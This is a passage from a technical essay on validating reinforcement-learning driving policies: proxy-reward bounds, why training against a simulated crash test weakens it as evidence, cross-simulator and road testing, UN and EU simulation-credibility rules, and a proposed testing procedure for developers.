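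However, a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour discourages good departures from the reference policy as well as bad ones. If the reference policy never swerves around a stopped car, the penalty discourages the swerve even where it would prevent a crash. Training on simulated failures is supposed to teach such behaviour. A weaker penalty permits it but also lets the policy exploit the score more.

### Robust optimisation over correlated proxies

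Liu and colleagues try to set the strength of the restraint by a rule. They assume that the true reward is unknown but has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations that the reference policy encounters. Many different rewards satisfy that condition. Their method, Max-Min, trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For any such reward, they prove that

true improvement ≥ r × A − √(1 − r²) × √(D − A²)

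where A is the policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above that of the reference policy, and D is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. The true improvement is in standard deviations too.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy scores one standard deviation higher on the proxy. If D is 2, the true improvement is at least 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. If the policy has to change much more to achieve the same score, so that D is 5, the bound is 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4. The policy may still be better than the reference, but this is no longer guaranteed. The further the policy moves from the reference, the larger the gain in score needed to guarantee an improvement.

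The researchers tested the method on five tasks, including traffic control, a simulated pandemic and insulin dosing, but not on a driving policy. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded speed, while the true reward depended on commuting time. Max-Min did better than ORPO under the worst-case reward, as expected, since it is trained for that case. A more convincing test used 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each level of correlation in the traffic and pandemic tasks. Max-Min had the highest average and the least variation over a wide range of correlation levels.

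Its use for driving is limited, partly because nobody knows r. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values for each task and settled on values between 0.3 and 0.9. The guarantee also holds only for policies that do only things the reference policy sometimes does. Some of the trained policies broke this condition, and the evaluation left out those runs.

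Rare crashes cause the most serious difficulty, because correlation is an average over all situations. Suppose the true reward varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, and a serious crash costs 100 points once in a million steps, or about once every 28 hours of driving at ten steps a second. A proxy that ignores crashes but matches the true reward everywhere else still has a correlation of 0.995 with it. A developer would need data on those crashes to distinguish this from a perfect correlation.

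## Keeping the safety test separate from the training

A low simulated crash rate is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe policy would be unlikely to achieve it. Training a policy to lower that rate weakens the evidence. If a safe policy has a 90% chance of passing a simulated test and an unsafe one has a 10% chance, a pass multiplies the odds that the policy is safe by nine. If training on the test raises the unsafe policy's chance of passing to 60%, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.5. The policy may have become much safer during training, but passing the test is now weaker evidence of that.

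### Risk that the simulator cannot represent

Suppose a policy's true risk is 10 crashes per million km, and the simulator can represent 8 of them. The other 2 involve things the simulator leaves out, such as standing water or distracted drivers. Training then removes 90% of the crashes the simulator can represent.

| Crashes per million km | Reported by the simulator | Outside the simulator | True total | True total ÷ report |
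|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1.25 |
| After training | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| After training, if the new driving style doubles the other risk | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 | 6 |

The outcome in the last row could occur if the policy learned to brake later and harder. Simulated drivers who always pay attention would stop in time behind it, but distracted human drivers might not.

Training made the car safer in both cases. The risk outside the simulator would have to rise from 2 to 9.2 to cancel the gain. But the simulator shows a 90% reduction in risk, while the true reduction is 72% in one case and 52% in the other.

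A safety margin based on the old policy doesn't solve this. Before training, a developer who knew the real crash rate could have corrected the simulator's figure by multiplying it by 1.25. After training, the same correction gives 1.0, far below either true total. Further training makes the mismatch worse. If another round cuts the simulated crashes from 0.8 to 0.08 and changes nothing else, the simulated rate again falls tenfold, but the true total falls only from 2.8 to 2.08.

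### Reusing scenarios, search methods and simulators

Developers can reuse the scenarios, search method or simulator from training in the safety test, but reusing each one hides a different kind of error.

A test that reuses the training scenarios can't show whether a policy has learned to drive better or has only learned those particular cases. Testing on held-out scenarios can show the difference, and in the example it might give a simulated risk of 3 instead of 0.8. Developers should hold out whole recordings, because two scenarios from the same drive share the street, the parked cars and the light. Luo and colleagues did this for their sealed test set. However, held-out scenarios from the same generator as the training scenarios can't reveal a hazard that the generator never produces.

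Testing a policy with the same search method used in training tends to miss the same failures. The cross-entropy method, for example, may converge on one type of crash, which training then removes. Repeating the search may then find almost nothing even though other types remain. A different method has a better chance of finding them, though splitting can also lose a type of failure early. Changing the safety function helps too. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single one biases the result, and suggest using several or choosing one at random. A policy trained to keep time-to-collision high could therefore also be tested with a search for runs in which it forces other cars to brake hard.

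Fresh searches need more simulation runs as the policy improves, but the increase can be modest. When the failure probability falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, plain sampling needs ten times as many runs, while splitting needs about 1.6 times as many in the ideal case.

An outside tester could run this search without access to the policy's code, because the method of Norden and colleagues needs only one number from each run. They used it to independently evaluate OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma AI, in simulated highway traffic. They estimated one failure every 1,250 miles (about 2,000 km), using roughly a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would need. The evaluation shows that such outside testing is practical, but not how well it detects overfitting, because nobody had trained OpenPilot against the search.

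A new search in the same simulator still can't find the crashes that the simulator leaves out, but a second simulator may represent some of them. Suppose the second simulator also represents 8 of the original 10 crashes per million km, and the training simulator represents only 7 of those 8. One crash is then only in the training simulator, one only in the second and one in neither. After training, the second simulator gives a rate of 0.7 + 1 = 1.7, or 0.7 + 2 = 2.7 if the new driving style doubles the risk that the training simulator leaves out. Both figures are still below the true totals of 2.8 and 4.8, but they show that the training simulator's figure of 0.8 is too low.

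The two simulators may have different scales, so the developer should compare the improvement in each, not only the final scores. Zhu and colleagues express the comparison as

I = (new score − old score in simulator A) − (new score − old score in simulator B)

If *I* isn't zero, the size of the gain depends on the simulator. The gain reverses only if the two differences have opposite signs, as happened for three of the five policies when only the component that executes the plan changed.

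A disagreement between simulators doesn't show which one is right, so the developer has to investigate it, for example on a test track. Agreement is weaker evidence if the simulators share code or data. If neither can represent standing water, for example, both will miss the crashes it causes.

Only driving on real roads includes every kind of risk, but measuring a low crash rate this way takes a long time. Suppose the simulator reports 0.8 crashes per million km after training. If this is correct and crashes are independent, the chance of three or more crashes in a million km is about 5%. If the true rate is 4.8, the chance is about 86%, so a million km would probably expose the error. If the true rate is 2.8, the developer would need about 3 million km for a similarly reliable test. The 200 km drive in Shanghai was far too short for either test, while the 700,000 km that Baidu drives with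 each new version comes close to the first of these distances. Training also can't have included new road data, because that traffic hadn't happened yet. Each new version of the policy needs new evidence, because the old version's record only partly applies to it.

| Test after training | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenarios | the policy has learned particular training cases | hazards that the generator never produces |
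| Fresh search against the new policy | new weaknesses, and old ones that the first search missed | crashes that the simulator can't represent |
| Second simulator | gains that depend on one simulator | flaws that both simulators share |
| Road driving | any difference between the simulator and reality | risks too rare to appear in the distance driven |

### Fixed scenarios or a new search

Norden and colleagues warn that fixed test sets lead to overfitting, and the case for tests that adapt to the policy rests on this warning. They give arguments for it but no experimental evidence.

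The argument for a sealed set is that it lets developers compare versions over time. Suppose one search finds 30 failures in the old policy and a later search finds 40 in the new one. The new policy may be worse, or the later search may have been better at finding failures.

Testing both policies on the same scenarios also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old policy fails in 100 of 10,000 fixed scenarios and the new one in 80, because it fixes 25 failures and introduces 5. Only 30 results have changed, so the improvement of 20 is about 3.7 standard errors. If each policy had been tested on its own random sample of 10,000 scenarios, the same improvement would be only 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

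Developers can also compare policies without a sealed set. A search that uses importance sampling or splitting estimates the failure probability under the base distribution, so results from different searches are comparable if the distribution, threshold and simulator stay the same. However, an estimate can also fall because the new search missed some failures. Fixed scenarios don't have this problem, but they may no longer include the situations in which the current policy is weakest. I would use both and treat a disagreement as a warning. If the policy improves on the fixed set but new searches still find as much risk as before, training has probably moved the failures to other situations.

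A sealed set also loses value each time developers use it to make a decision. Suppose a policy that is too dangerous to release has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If developers submit ten equally dangerous versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The chance is lower when similar versions are tested on the same set, because they tend to pass or fail together. But it rises if developers learn which scenarios each version failed, because they can tune the next version to those cases.

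Keeping the scenarios secret and reporting only the total score slows this down. But developers need the details of a failure to fix it, so any scenario they have seen should leave the secret set. When the whole set needs replacing, they can test one version of the policy on both the old and new sets. They can then use the two results to relate old scores to new ones and keep tracking progress.

### What regulators require

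In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several paragraphs of the regulation, which requires manufacturers to explain how they choose scenarios and to set measures and targets for how well their tests cover the conditions in which the car will drive. Assessors then judge the combined results from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Foretellix sells software for measuring this coverage, so it has an interest in emphasising the requirement.

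A simulation can cover a condition and still model it inaccurately. For example, a test plan can include flooded roads even if the simulated car drives through water too easily. The requirement to combine simulation with track and road results helps more with this problem, because those results can expose the error.

The rules also cover the simulator itself. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London, who works for the simulation software vendor rFpro, summarises the draft of a parallel Global Technical Regulation (GTR). The draft would require manufacturers to document their simulation tools' limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. It sets no minimum level of accuracy but requires quality in proportion to the risk. London expects the documentation to let authorities review the whole development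 process after an incident.

Neither Foretellix nor London discusses simulators that developers also use for training, so it is unclear whether the full UN texts do. A draft guidance document on how to apply the rules is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports plans for at least two rounds of amendments to both regulations. Sources disagree about when the new rules take effect. Foretellix gives January 2027 for Regulation No. 185, while Autonomous Vehicle International reported that "the regulation" would enter into force about a month after the decision.

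The European Union already has detailed rules for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains a chapter on the credibility of simulation. In its original version, manufacturers have to:

- justify how large a difference between simulated and real results they accept;
- identify the inputs that affect the results most, and estimate the total uncertainty;
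- add safety margins that reflect this uncertainty;
- keep every version of the simulator that produced certification data, and be able to repeat random runs exactly.

The approval authority reviews the documentation and may run its own physical tests. The regulation also calls for manufacturers to quantify the effect of their modelling assumptions, and suggests comparing different modelling approaches where possible. Such a comparison is close to a cross-simulator check, but the regulation doesn't require a second simulator.

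The chapter contains no rule for a simulator that has also trained the policy. Under the nearest provision, an assessment of how critical a simulation tool is must consider how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system. An authority could reasonably apply this to training, since training is about as strong an influence as a simulator can have. But manufacturers may carry over results from earlier credibility assessments, and the chapter doesn't require them to validate the simulator again after training a policy in it. In the example, a manufacturer could show that the simulator gives 8 crashes when the true number is 10, and justify that difference. It could then still rely on the assessment after training, when the simulator gives 0.8 and the true number is 4.8.

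Another chapter requires manufacturers to report serious crashes without delay and to show every year that performance on the road is consistent with the safety assessment made before the vehicle went on sale. This could reveal the difference between 0.8 and 4.8, but only after the cars are in service.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver-assistance systems, which still need a human driver. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, includes a separate annex on the credibility of simulation. In the United States, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) is a request for public comments on the draft GTR and does not itself set requirements for manufacturers.

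### A procedure for developers

Researchers have tested several of the following steps separately. Combining them into one procedure is a proposal.

1. Before training, divide the recordings into training, development and sealed sets, and keep each drive in a single set. Write down the base distribution, the safety functions and the result that the policy must achieve for release. Luo and colleagues have used such a division in practice. Fixing the release criteria in advance is a proposal.

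2. Test the original policy in the training simulator and in a second one, so that there is a baseline for both. Zhu and colleagues made this kind of before-and-after comparison with two ways of executing the same policy's plans.

3. Train in one simulator and use only the development set to choose between versions. Luo and colleagues tested this step.

4. Stop changing the policy and start a new search against it. Dagdanov and colleagues tested repeated searches of this kind. Using a different search method and safety function from those used in training is a proposal.

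5. Run the old and new policies in the second simulator and compare the gains. Zhu and colleagues tested this comparison by changing a single component. Extending it to a separately built simulator is a proposal. If the gain shrinks sharply or reverses, find out why before going further.

6. Test the final version once on the sealed set and give the developers only the total. Luo and colleagues kept their sealed set out of all decisions during training. Withholding the details and linking successive sets through a shared version are proposals.

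7. Drive the new version on real roads with a safety operator, over a distance chosen in advance to detect a specific difference from the simulator's estimate. Baidu already drives long distances before each release. Choosing the distance from the size of the error that the test should detect is a proposal based on standard statistics.

8. If any of these tests reveals a failure, use it in training, remove that scenario from the safety test and replace it. Then repeat the procedure from step 3 with a new search. Dagdanov and colleagues tested the return of failures to training, but the rule for replacing test scenarios is a proposal.
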